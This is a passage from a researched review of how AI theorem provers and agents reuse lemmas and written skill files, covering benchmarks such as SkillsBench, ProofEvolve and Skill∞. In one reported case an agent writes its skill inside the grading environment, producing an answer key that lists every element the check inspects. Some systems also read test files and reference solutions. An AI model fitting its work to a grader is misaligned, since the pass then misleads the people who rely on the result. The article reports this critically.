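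TroVE's largest lead was in precalculus, where it scored 20% compared with the plain model's 15%. But Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found no learned functions in that subject. If the library helped there, it was probably by prompting the model to import a symbolic algebra package.

Voting discarded many correct answers. If each system had always picked a correct answer when one of its 15 programs produced it, TroVE would have solved 44% of the questions and the plain model 43%. A better way of choosing answers could add up to 19 percentage points to either system's score. Although both systems generated the same number of programs, TroVE took 148 hours to run the full set of questions and the plain model took 84.

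### How far these results reach

The evidence against direct reuse is strong for both systems because it comes from full counts of their solutions, but the evidence from ablations is weaker. A test on 12 problems puts a shared library at a disadvantage because there are few problems to share lemmas between. The tests with GPT-4o and o3-mini covered at most a fifth of the test set, about 49 problems. The re-examinations of TroVE used only CodeLlama-7B, which is far weaker than current models.

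Part of LEGO-Prover's original result also remains unexplained. In the 2025 tests, Draft-Sketch-Prove came within three points of its published score. LEGO-Prover, however, solved only 25.8% of the test problems with GPT-4o-mini, about half of its published 50.0%, and rewording the prompts made no difference.

The choice of problems may matter most. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues read through MATH and suspected that its questions share little beyond what standard Python packages already provide. Stored functions could still help with other tasks, such as TroVE's image questions, where the model has to combine unfamiliar functions for locating and cropping objects. The published success rate on those questions rose from 37% to 44%. In preliminary tests on tables, Sesterhenn and colleagues got results that agreed with theirs on mathematics, but they did not retest the image questions.

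### Lemma pools that serve one problem

Lemmas are central to some of the strongest theorem provers since 2025. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, uses them on its hardest problems. It starts with an empty lemma pool and about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for instance that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each one, adds the proven ones to the pool as lemmas, and uses those to come up with new conjectures. After several days the pool holds thousands of lemmas, and the system uses hundreds of the most promising ones for the final proof. Together with a separate geometry program, Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

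Seed-Prover reuses these lemmas only between attempts at the same problem, so it resembles the version of LEGO-Prover in which each problem had its own library. Its success shows the value of breaking up a hard problem and keeping partial results, which is a different benefit from reuse across tasks.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) also keeps proven lemmas only for the rest of the same proof. It learns from other problems through reinforcement learning, which updates the model's weights, and not by building a library. During this training, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 15 to 10. The full system solved 88% of PutnamBench, a set of 660 undergraduate competition problems.

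*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) arranges the lemmas for a theorem in a tree and lets later attempts refer to those already proven, but this reuse is also limited to one theorem. Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit in LEAP, a recent prover that shares lemmas between the branches of a proof, in their paper *ProofEvolve*.

### Provers that carry lemmas to new problems

A few systems from 2026 do aim at reuse across problems. *CircuitProver* (2026), which verifies hardware designs, removes circuit-specific names and assumptions from a theorem before storing it, so that the theorem can apply to other circuits.

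*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows DreamCoder's cycle of solving and compressing. Xujie Si, who had helped re-examine LEGO-Prover, also worked on DreamProver. In the wake phase, DreamProver tries to prove 100 training theorems from one area of mathematics. In the sleep phase, it groups similar intermediate results, has a language model propose a more general lemma for each group, and drops rarely used lemmas. The libraries stay below 100 lemmas, small enough to give the model every lemma at once.

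| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used on test problems | Total uses | Test theorems proved | Proofs that use the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 104 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 37 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 18 |

Every use in the table applies a lemma from the training theorems to a new theorem, which LEGO-Prover almost never did. Repeated use is common only for inequalities, where DreamProver used each lemma 2.7 times on average, excluding lemmas it never used. The averages in the other two areas were 1.3 and 1.2.

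In an ablation on the 154 inequality problems, DreamProver solved 104 with its library and 55 without. With lemmas collected in a single pass and retrieved by similarity, as in LEGO-Prover, it solved 61. With a large library built without the grouping step, it solved 53. DreamProver used about half as many tokens per test problem as Hilbert, a strong prover without a library, but that count excludes the tokens spent building the library.

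In a more controlled test, Ye and colleagues had the open model Qwen3.5-397B attempt 9,968 theorems once each, and stored the 5,546 proofs that passed the checker. The model then attempted 744 other theorems once each, with or without eight stored proofs in its prompt.

| Proofs in the prompt | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.5% |
| Eight chosen at random | 49.6% |
| Eight most relevant | 53.4% |

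All three versions had one attempt and no chance to correct errors, so extra attempts can't explain the gain. The comparison with random proofs also rules out the explanation that any examples would have helped. This is good evidence that earlier solutions give a small benefit. The reuse is mostly soft, since in 92% of the cases where the model succeeded only with relevant proofs, its proof did not copy any of them in full. But many of these cases must be due to chance. Over three runs, the model proved a theorem only with the library 351 times, but the net gain was about 87. It must therefore have proved a theorem only without the library about 264 times.

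Building the library took close to 10,000 attempts, enough for about 13 extra attempts at each of the 744 theorems. The library would have to be used for many more theorems to justify those attempts, unless the stored proofs were worth having anyway. Using 1,000 stored proofs raised the success rate by 3.3 points, only slightly less than the 3.9 points gained from using all 5,546.

The benefit was much larger in a separate experiment, where Ye and colleagues constructed families of theorems in which later ones build on lemmas from earlier ones. ProofEvolve solved 19.8% of these theorems when its library could grow from one theorem to the next, and 7.3% when they emptied the library before each theorem.

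## Written skills for agents: what people's skills add and what agents' own skills add

DreamProver and ProofEvolve store lemmas and proofs that a proof checker has confirmed. Agents that fill in forms or analyse river data have no such check on their procedures. Many of these agents load written skills, which are mostly plain-language instructions. Skills written by people raise the agents' success rates considerably, but this gain comes from human knowledge, not from agents reusing their own solutions. Skills that agents write without testing add little or do harm. When agents test and revise their skills, the skills do help, but so far mostly on the task they came from or a close variant.

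### A folder that the agent opens in stages

Anthropic introduced the current format, called Agent Skills, in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name and a short description, followed by the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads such a folder. At first the agent sees only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If one looks useful for the task, the agent reads the full instructions, and it opens the other files when it needs them. Voyager chose its stored programs by comparing embeddings, whereas here the language model chooses from a list. The agent may therefore never use a skill with a poor description, even if the instructions are good.

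Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested in *SkillJuror* whether splitting a skill into several files helps. For 82 tasks, they had a language model write the same content both as one long SKILL.md and as a short one that points to other files. With the second version, agents consulted 3.85 parts of the skill per run instead of 1.18. They passed 17 more of 410 runs, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. This could be chance, since the standard error would be about 3.5 points if the runs were independent and half of them passed.

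The format spread quickly. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode all load the same folders. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and just over two million a few months later. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of different skills is lower. Of the 767,430 skills they could download, 60% contained only a SKILL.md file, and the median file had about 1,200 tokens. The average skill scored 6.2 on their 12-point quality scale.

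### What curated skills add

SkillsBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 87 tasks in eight areas. Contributors took the skills from public repositories or their own earlier work. Reviewers rejected skills that revealed file names, numbers or commands from a solution. The task instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice them itself. The agent attempts each task three times with skills and three times without, and a script checks the results.

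Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of a model with a harness, the program that connects the model to files and tools. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The same skills can help a model more in one harness than in another. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18 points in Claude Code and 11 in OpenHands.

The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with procedures that are rare in the models' training data. This agrees with the description-length argument that a stored fragment saves most when the model can't predict it. Chen and colleagues describe a separate benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, as a test of the same question for work in existing software repositories.

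Stronger models did not consistently gain less from skills. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rates without them and still gained 16 to 20 points, while the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.

In one task, the agent has to use river data to identify flood-risk stations. Without skills, 1.9% of attempts succeeded. The curated skill names the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the exact functions for fitting it. With this skill, 68.5% of attempts succeeded.

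Skills helped less when there were many of them or their instructions were very long. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained less than one point on average. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. In some of these, the skill prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked.

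The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than an ordinary user would see. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills came from the top quarter of the quality scale, and each one suited its task. Li and colleagues also didn't run a control with irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain may have come from the longer prompt.

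*FinSkillBench* found a similar gain in investment management. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) tested nine models on 12 kinds of task, such as choosing a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash. Curated skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528, where 1 is perfect, excluding one model that failed every task. But the skills came with working programs for the calculations, which agents without skills couldn't use. Most of the gain came from tasks that need heavy computation. The score for finding the best portfolio without constraints, for example, rose from 0.247 to 0.719, while the score for extracting figures from company filings, which mostly takes simple arithmetic, didn't rise. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the instructions and how much from the programs.

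In both benchmarks, people who had solved this kind of problem before wrote down the procedure, and the agent had no part in finding it. Like the results with ODYSSEY's ready-made skills in Minecraft, these results show how much a good library helps an agent that receives one, but not whether the agent could have built it.

### Skills that agents write before they start

SkillsBench also tests skills that the agent writes itself. In a first session, the agent sees the task and a guide from Anthropic on writing skills, and is told to write something reusable and not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempts the task with only these skills. Bek and colleagues instead let the agent write its skills within the same session. Tao and colleagues repeated the SkillsBench comparison with a newer model on 83 of the tasks.

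| Test | No skills | Agent's own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| SkillsBench, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| SkillsBench, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |
| SkillsBench, Codex with GPT-6 Luna | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% |
| FinSkillBench, eight models | 0.366 | 0.371 | 0.528 |

In the first three rows, which come from Li and colleagues, the agent's own skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. In the other two tests, they had almost no effect. In FinSkillBench, writing the skills raised the median number of tokens per task from about 20,000 to 40,000.

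Li and colleagues read the logs of 12 runs to explain the losses, choosing runs where the conditions differed sharply. One of the three causes they found was that the agent often never used the skills. In ten runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, it did not list, open or mention them.

In Claude Code, the session that wrote the skill and the session meant to solve the task shared one trial, so writing the skill sometimes left the task undone. On a task about exporting a 3D model, the first session produced a correct file as a test but left it in a temporary folder, because it was not supposed to solve the task. The trial ended before the second session produced anything.

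The third cause was a mistake that the skill stated as fact. For a task that required the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and added a conversion to the script. Both later attempts ran the script without questioning it and were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warns against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to accept millimetres as well, which weakens the example.

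These causes don't fully explain the results. A skill that an agent never opens should leave the agent's score unchanged, yet the losses were largest with Codex and Gemini CLI, which often didn't open the skills. Even if the few missing runs were all counted as failures, they would account for only about one point of the loss with Codex and three with Gemini CLI.

In the clearest success, the agent had to repair an unstable web page, and it wrote its skill inside the environment where the task would be graded. The skill listed the faulty components and every element the check would inspect. This was not reuse either, because the skill was an answer key for that one page.

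The size of the loss also depends on the procedure. According to Bek and colleagues, self-generated skills had no benefit on average in an earlier version of SkillsBench with 86 tasks. The current version separates the writer from the solver, so the solver starts without anything the writer noticed but didn't write down.

A more basic objection to drawing conclusions about learning from these tests is that the agent writes its skill before attempting the task, so it has no solution to store. It can only write down what the model already knows or can see in the task's files, and nobody tests the skill before the agent relies on it. Bek and colleagues acknowledge that self-generated skills may be useful if they persist over many tasks and the agent can test and correct them, but their benchmark doesn't cover that case.

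### Revising skills after test runs

In *SkillEvolver*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let an agent practise before it finishes its skill. For each of 83 SkillsBench tasks, they generate a practice variant with different data and file names, and sometimes from a different field. Four agents try the variant with different strategies. Another agent compares the successful attempts with the failed ones and writes a skill. Four fresh agents then try the variant with this skill, and the writing agent corrects the skill where it misled them or they ignored it. A separate session checks the skill for details that apply only to the practice variant.

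With Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate on the original tasks was 29.9% without skills, 43.6% with skills written by people and 56.9% with SkillEvolver's skills. Without the second round of attempts, SkillEvolver's pass rate was 48.2%. The whole process, including five final test runs, cost $3.92 per task.

Tao and colleagues' system, Skill∞, uses the same practice variants. An agent examines failed runs, writes up to four revised versions of a skill, and has an independent reviewer reject those that make no real change or that no agent opens. The agent follows written instructions for this work, called the meta-skill, which it can revise like any other skill.

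With GPT-6 Luna, Skill∞ succeeded in 60.7% of attempts, compared with 56.4% for people's skills and 45.5% for no skills. The lead over people's skills is about 18 more successes in 415 attempts, but Skill∞ also led by 5.3 points with another model and by 3.6 points in another harness. SkillEvolver reached 54.5% in this comparison, slightly below people's skills, so its large lead in the original experiment did not carry over to a newer model.

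Skill∞ scored 92% in mathematics, compared with 40% for people's skills, and was also ahead in software engineering and media production. People's skills were ahead by 10 to 17 points in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, where an agent may need specialist knowledge that a few practice runs don't reveal.

### What feedback the revised skills had

Both systems learn from more than their own attempts. SkillEvolver's writing agent may read the practice variant's test file if the runs don't answer a question, and the reference solution if the test file doesn't answer it either. In Skill∞, the agent receives the complete practice task, including the tests and a reference solution.

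In an example from Tao and colleagues, an agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene and failed because it grouped nested parts wrongly. The note justifying the revised skill refers to the program that generated the correct answers and describes how that program groups the parts. The revised skill states the same rule and includes a script that applies it. With this skill, the agent passed all five tests. The agent located the mistake and wrote the script, but the rule came from the supplied solution.

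The comparison with people's skills is therefore uneven. People wrote theirs for a whole class of problems, without regard to the benchmark, while SkillEvolver and Skill∞ fitted each skill to a close variant of the test task. A person who could revise a skill after seeing the same tests would probably improve it too.

The agent without skills also had much less computation. To develop a skill, Skill∞ used 8.7 million input tokens, most of which the model could read from a cache at lower cost. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an attempt without a skill took about 0.4 million tokens, so the same number would be enough for roughly 20 attempts. Extra attempts would help only if the agent could recognise the correct one. A closer comparison would give the agent the practice task and its solution without first turning them into a skill. Neither team ran this test.

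Because the final tasks contain new data, the skills must hold more than a stored answer. But each skill serves one type of task, and neither system builds a library that different tasks share. Even within one type of task, a skill learned in practice can fail on the real task. For one SkillsBench task, the agent practised on a medical form and learned to leave a field empty if the description didn't mention it. The real task was a court form, where some fields the description doesn't mention need an explicit "no". The agent completed this form in all four attempts without a skill and failed in all five with one.

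### Skills from an agent's own successful runs

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that comes closer to storing its own solutions. The agent first attempts each task without skills. If a run succeeds, the agent turns it into a skill, tests any code the skill contains and revises the skill if a check fails. It can also add notes to the skill about later uses. Lin and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.5 on 75 SkillsBench tasks, running each task five times with the finished skill.

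| Tasks | No skills | Agent's own skills | People's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |
| The 47 for which it made a skill | 74.9% | 85.2% | 81.2% |

The agent made usable skills for only 47 tasks, and Lin and colleagues counted the other 28 as failures. This barely matters because, judging by the two rows, the agent also scored zero on those 28 tasks without skills. With people's skills, it scored about 24% on them.

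The agent's own skills therefore made it more reliable on tasks it could already solve at least some of the time, but did not help on the others, because the method requires each skill to start from a successful attempt. OOPS has the same restriction. SkillEvolver and Skill∞ solved some tasks that the agent had not solved either without skills or with people's skills, but they could consult tests and reference solutions.

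MUSE-Autoskill's 10-point gain on the 47 tasks was also measured by repeating the tasks that produced the skills. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the benefit. They inspected the skills and found no stored answers, but some contained file names, folders or numerical ranges from the original run. One skill for controlling a heating system lowered the success rate from 80% to 20%, because its method of tuning the controller was less reliable on fresh data.

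For an agent that does the same job repeatedly, such a skill can still soon save more tokens and time than it took to write. Writing one took a median of 364,000 tokens and 156 seconds. Later runs took 499,000 tokens instead of 579,000, and 435 seconds instead of 729. At these medians, the savings exceed the tokens used for writing after five uses, and the time after one. This excludes the original successful run, which the agent needed anyway to complete the task.

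The skills also worked in a different agent program, Hermes, which used the same model. Its success rate on the 47 tasks rose from 59% to 83% with these skills and to 64% with people's skills. So the skills did not depend on the program that had written them, although this test again used the original tasks.

On a second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, which has 100 versions of 20 tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 43% to 48% with its own skills and to 72% with skills written by people. The agent attempted each version once per condition, so the five-point gain from its own skills could be due to chance.

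### What carries over between tasks

In one Skill∞ experiment, the agent developed a single skill for three tasks, each of which was to make a different type of neural network run faster on a graphics processor. With the skill, the networks ran on average 1.62 times as fast as the original programs, compared with 1.02 times without a skill. Two of them ran 1.87 and 1.97 times as fast, so the third can hardly have gained anything. The agent had practised on these same three networks, so the result doesn't show that the skill would help with others.

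The meta-skill is the only item in these experiments that the agent refined on some tasks and then used for many others. Skill∞ reached 55.9% on SkillsBench with the original version, which people supplied, and 60.7% with the refined one. The refinement took about as many tokens as developing 11 ordinary skills. Spread across the 83 skills, that added less than 15% to the tokens used for each.

The agent's main change was to tighten its rule for choosing between versions of a skill. The original rule let it keep a revision that scored no better than the previous version if the revision addressed a known problem. The new rule also requires evidence from the run that the problem has shrunk. This raised the average improvement on the practice tasks from 0.55 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 means going from never succeeding to always succeeding.

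Tao and colleagues present this as recursive self-improvement, since the agent follows its improved instructions when it revises them again. But the gains did not compound in this experiment. The second revision only equalled the first, and two more brought no further progress. The budget allowed only four revisions, too few to show whether such gains would continue.

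## Skill libraries after many rewrites and at large sizes

Skill∞ stopped after four revisions, but other researchers have had models rewrite the same skills up to 30 times or have enlarged a library to thousands of entries. When models rewrite expert skills without feedback, the skills get worse, because the models mostly drop what they would not have written. In larger libraries, agents more often fail to find a skill that would help. Some of these failures come from the number of entries and some from bad entries, and agents can avoid many of them by loading only a few skills in a short form.

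### Thirty rewrites without feedback

Skills need updating when a tool changes or when a project with different conventions adopts them. Often no task is available to test the new version. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) mention in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* that the agent program Hermes by default edits its skills without testing the changes.

Guo and colleagues gave each of six models an expert's skill, a one-sentence description of its topic and the instruction to find problems and improve the skill. The model rewrote the skill 30 times, each time starting from the latest version, without seeing a task, a result or a judgement. The same model then used the rewritten skills as an agent on SkillsBench's 87 tasks, with one skill per task. Guo and colleagues also tested the skills on two sets of questions, one on logic and one on medical calculations. For these,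 the model read the skill in its prompt and answered directly.

| Skill | SkillsBench | Logic | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 71% | 81.1% |
| Expert's original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After 1 rewrite | 33.1% | 81.0% | 84.8% |
| After 30 rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |

Nearly half of the loss on SkillsBench came with the first rewrite. One model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, gained 2.3 points from its first rewrite but ended 11.5 points below its original score. After 30 rounds, all six models did worse on all three benchmarks. On the two sets of questions, they did no better with the rewritten skills than without them. SkillsBench doesn't allow this comparison because no agent worked without a skill there.

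Most of these figures come from one attempt per task, so chance affects them. When GPT-5.6-Luna repeated every task at least 16 times, its average loss was 13.2 points, compared with 23.0 in the main test. Using the lower figure would reduce the average loss for the six models from 14.6 points to about 13. The rewritten skills did worse in all 16 complete evaluations, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt. Even with 16 attempts per task, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 75% of the tasks with the original skills and 63% with the rewritten ones.

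### What a rewrite removes

To see what rewriting removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten versions of each skill from its one-sentence topic alone. They then split each expert-written original into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, which gave 6,605 items for SkillsBench. A language model judged which of the ten versions stated each item, and whether rewriting the original preserved the item's full meaning.

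After 30 rounds, an average of 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten unaided skills had survived, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none, across all six models and all three benchmarks. The gap remained when two other models repeated part of the judging. Ten samples seem to be enough to find what a model doesn't write, since the items missing from GPT-5.6-Luna's first ten skills appeared only 1.1% of the time in 30 further skills.

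A model that rewrites text without feedback has only that text and its own knowledge, so it has no evidence that an unfamiliar file path or threshold matters. It can easily drop such a detail or replace it with a more common one. The next round starts from the shortened text and usually can't restore the detail. Of the expert-only items lost in the first rewrite on SkillsBench, 6% were present again after 30 rounds, compared with 30% of the other lost items. The first rewrite removed about half of the expert-only items, and each later round caused a net loss of about 3% of those that remained.

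Rewriting with a different model would probably not help much. On average, 82% of the items that one model never wrote were also missing from another model's unaided skills. When GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol used each other's rewritten skills, both still did worse than with the originals.

### Putting the lost content back

If the description-length argument is right, rewriting should remove the most valuable content first. Guo and colleagues tested this by deleting any sentences in the round-30 skills that contradicted the lost items, then restoring those items.

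| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | Logic | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| With expert-only items restored | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| With the other lost items restored | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| With all lost items restored | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the expert-only items that rewriting had removed recovered twice as many points as restoring the other removed items. But rewriting had removed more expert-only items, so about 1.8 times as many were restored, judging by the published loss rates. The gain per item was therefore about the same for both kinds. This comparison shows that the lost content mattered, but not that an expert-only item is worth more than another.

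In a second test, which controlled for the amount of text, Guo and colleagues deleted about a quarter of each original skill, removing either expert-only items or the same number of words from the other items. The pass rate fell by 4.6 points when they removed expert-only items and rose by 0.6 points when they removed other text. The difference is nine of 174 runs, so it could be due to chance.

The clearest evidence comes from τ²-bench, where an agent serves customers according to the written rules of an airline or a retailer. Thirty rewrites of these rules lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate from 64.0% to 25.6% and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. Restoring the lost rules that the models had not written on their own raised the rates to 48.2% and 37.8%. Restoring the other lost rules instead gave 23.2% and 19.5%. A model may know a reasonable way to clean a spreadsheet, but it can't work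 out a particular company's rules.

Guo and colleagues also present SkillDiff, which leaves the expert's text unchanged. It tags the expert-only items and adds an instruction to include them as written in the agent's plan. The pass rate on SkillsBench rose for all six models, by 1.1 to 12.6 points and by 4.8 on average. Without the model that gained most, the average is 3.2 points, or about three tasks. They did not test the tags on random items, so part of the gain may come from the added instruction, which also serves as a reminder to follow the skill.

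### Rewriting with feedback

Feedback adds information that neither the old text nor the model contains. SkillEvolver and Skill∞ used it to improve their skills, and an agent that can compare two versions of a skill can at least reject the worse one. But a rewritten skill can pass the tests even if the rewrite removed something needed only for other tasks.

Guo and colleagues mention two cases where revisions with feedback went wrong. In a side experiment with SkillLearnBench, model-written skills were revised four times based on the agent's own runs, and accuracy rose and then fell. These skills had no expert knowledge to lose, but later rounds may have lost lessons from earlier ones. ACE, a method that updates an agent's written instructions from results, also lost detail when it rewrote the whole text, so its developers switched to small, incremental updates.

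Four rounds are far fewer than 30, and long series of revisions with feedback are rare. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Yubo Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on changing skill libraries, 103 of them from 2026. It finds that benchmarks often report only final performance, not how the library developed. In one benchmark it cites, agents often used their skills but gained little from them.

### Choosing among more skills

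Adding skills to a library can also make it less useful, even if the existing skills stay the same, because the agent has more descriptions to choose from.

Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how often a language model picks the right skill from libraries of 5 to 200. Accuracy stayed stable up to a certain size and then dropped sharply. Similar descriptions caused much of this drop, so the difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of skills. In large libraries, the model chose more reliably with a hierarchy, where it first picks a category and then a skill within it. With 196 skills in 14 equal categories, it compares 14 category descriptions and then 14 skill descriptions, instead of 196 at once. However, if it picks the wrong category, it can't pick the right skill.

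In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found an earlier and gentler decline. They installed 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills in Claude Code, always including the one that fitted the task. Most of the drop came between one skill and ten, especially for weaker models, with little further change up to 30. In most of the failures, agents opened no skill, and they seldom chose a wrong one.

The two results are compatible. Thirty skills may be too few to reach the sharp drop in the other experiment. The tests also allow different mistakes, because the selector in Xiaoxiao Li's set-up always returns a skill, while an agent in Claude Code can start working without one. With ten skills, the agent's main difficulty is noticing that one is relevant. Telling similar skills apart becomes important in larger libraries, or when descriptions overlap. The few wrong choices in Han and colleagues' test mostly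 involved broad skills such as those for software architecture.

How often a model opens the right skill can also depend on the program that runs it. Across the full benchmark of 177 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the right skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 did so in about 97% of runs in both. When Han and colleagues put the complete skill into the prompt from the start, models used it more often but followed it no better once they had begun. Skills with abstract names, such as "tdd" for test-driven development, gained most from this, so clearer names might achieve some of the same effect with almost no effort.

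Opening more skills doesn't always help, however. On 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but didn't need its procedure, the models that were best at using skills also tended to be the most likely to use one unnecessarily. Following only part of a skill can also do harm. Han and colleagues scored how closely each run followed the skill, from 0 to 1. Runs that scored below about 0.5 completed less of the task than runs without any skills, often because the agent adopted the prescribed tools or format but didn't finish the procedure.

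### Telling size from bad entries

As a library grows, it usually collects duplicates, outdated instructions and broken scripts. In *SkillOps*, Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) tried to separate the effect of size from the effect of these bad entries, using libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills. They started with 229 curated skills and added duplicates and deliberately damaged copies, for example with an outdated reference or a missing check. In one series, about half of the entries were bad throughout, and in the other, the share rose from 15% to 90%. GPT-4o-mini planned household tasks from ALFWorld, and a plan counted as a success if it matched the recorded sequence of actions exactly.

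| How the agent chose skills | Constant share, 200 skills | Constant share, 2,000 skills | Rising share, 200 skills | Rising share, 2,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by the language model | 51.0% | 52.4% | 51.0% | 49.4% |
| Search by keywords and similarity | 42.7% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 35.9% |
| Following links between skills | 42.7% | 49.0% | 44.1% | 42.0% |
| SkillWeaver's method | 39.6% | 43.2% | 41.6% | 40.9% |

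As the library grew, three of the four methods held steady or improved when the share of bad entries stayed constant, but slipped by one or two points when it rose. At 2,000 skills, the bad entries made a 7-point difference for the method that follows links. Search lost about 7 points whether or not that share rose, so its problem was the number of entries.

These results are weaker evidence about real libraries than the sizes suggest. All the additional entries were copies of the original 229 skills, so the experiment tests how well an agent copes with clutter rather than what it gains from more knowledge. The share of bad entries is also uncertain. Song and colleagues describe it as constant in the first series, but their breakdown lists no damaged skills in the library of 200 and 50% in libraries of 500 or more.

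The paper's own system, SkillOps, stayed close to 80% at every size. It records what each skill requires and produces, and combines skills only if these fit together. It also received structured details of each task that the methods in the table didn't have. In a separate test with 200 skills, ranking by the language model matched SkillOps at 79.5% when it also had these details.

SkillOps also maintains the library by merging duplicates, repairing or removing faulty skills and adding missing checks, using fixed rules and almost no calls to a language model. Without this maintenance, its success rate fell by 7.6 points with either 200 or 1,000 skills. Other agents gained much less from a maintained library of 200 skills, with six of seven improving by 0.5 to 2.9 points. According to the same breakdown, a library of that size contained only curated skills, so there was little to clean up.

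### Loading fewer skills in a shorter form

An agent can limit the utility problem by loading only the few skills most similar to the task, as Voyager does. It can also load them in a shorter form. *SKILLALIGN* (Ren, Kang and Zhang, 2026) compared these two measures using a library of 1,000 skills. The search returned five skills for each ALFWorld task and eight for each SkillsBench task.

| Skills in the prompt | Tokens of skill text on ALFWorld | ALFWorld, MiniMax M2.7 | ALFWorld, GPT-5.3-Codex | SkillsBench, GPT-5.3-Codex |
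|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.7% | 89.3% | 27.4% |
| All 1,000, in full | 900,000 | 47.9% | 88.6% | 24.8% |
| All 1,000, summarised | 25,200 | 72.1% | 93.6% | 30.8% |
| The most similar, in full | 4,700 | 73.6% | 92.9% | 31.8% |
| The most similar, summarised | 300 | 69.3% | 94.0% | 32.2% |
| The most similar, as brief hints | 80 | 75.0% | 94.3% | 28.9% |

Loading every skill in full gave worse results than having no skills. Ren and colleagues say distraction may not be the only cause, because 900,000 tokens can exceed what a model accepts, and some of the text may never have reached it. The last three rows give a more useful comparison. For household tasks, hints of about 16 tokens per skill worked as well as the full text. For technical tasks they didn't, and summaries that kept each skill's conditions, steps and risks did better.

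The summaries also became less useful as the library grew further. In a test with MiniMax M2.7 that loaded every skill in the library, the success rate with summaries peaked at 1,000 skills and fell at 2,000.

Shortening helped here but hurt in the experiment with 30 rewrites. One likely reason is that Ren and colleagues kept the original and made each summary directly from it, so errors couldn't build up. Human reviewers found that 5% of the summaries they sampled left out something the task required. Ordinary summaries of about the same length generally did worse, so the form of the summary mattered as well as its length.

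Similarity search can miss a skill that a task needs only indirectly, such as one that prepares the input for another skill. Graph of Skills records which skills depend on each other and retrieves linked skills together. When Ren and colleagues replaced similarity search with this method, SkillsBench scores rose in all 12 combinations of model and skill format, by 1.1 points on average. On ALFWorld, success rates fell in seven of the 12 combinations and rose in four. The links may matter more for technical tasks, where one step often uses the output of another.

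### Storing shared sections once

Skills often overlap without being duplicates. A skill for cleaning spreadsheets and one for making pivot tables may both explain how to tidy the column headings and check the number of rows. *SkillZip* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles this overlap much as DreamCoder and Stitch handle repeated code. It splits skills into sections, finds groups of sections that recur and stores each group once as a macro. For a new task, it retrieves only the necessary sections and expands a macro if the agent needs the details.

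Compression could easily remove a condition or a check, as free rewriting does. SkillZip therefore accepts a macro only if it keeps the inputs and outputs, the steps it depends on and a way to verify the result. It also keeps links to the original text. The compressed library took up less than a third of the original space and kept 99.2% of the dependencies intact.

With this library, agents scored up to 12.2 points higher on ALFWorld than with SkillDAG, the strongest alternative. Tan and colleagues report that SkillZip kept its retrieval advantage over other methods as the library grew from 200 to 100,000 skills. Accuracy may have fallen as the library grew, but the result shows that useful retrieval is possible far beyond the sizes at which choosing from a plain list fails.

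### Skills that work alone but fail together

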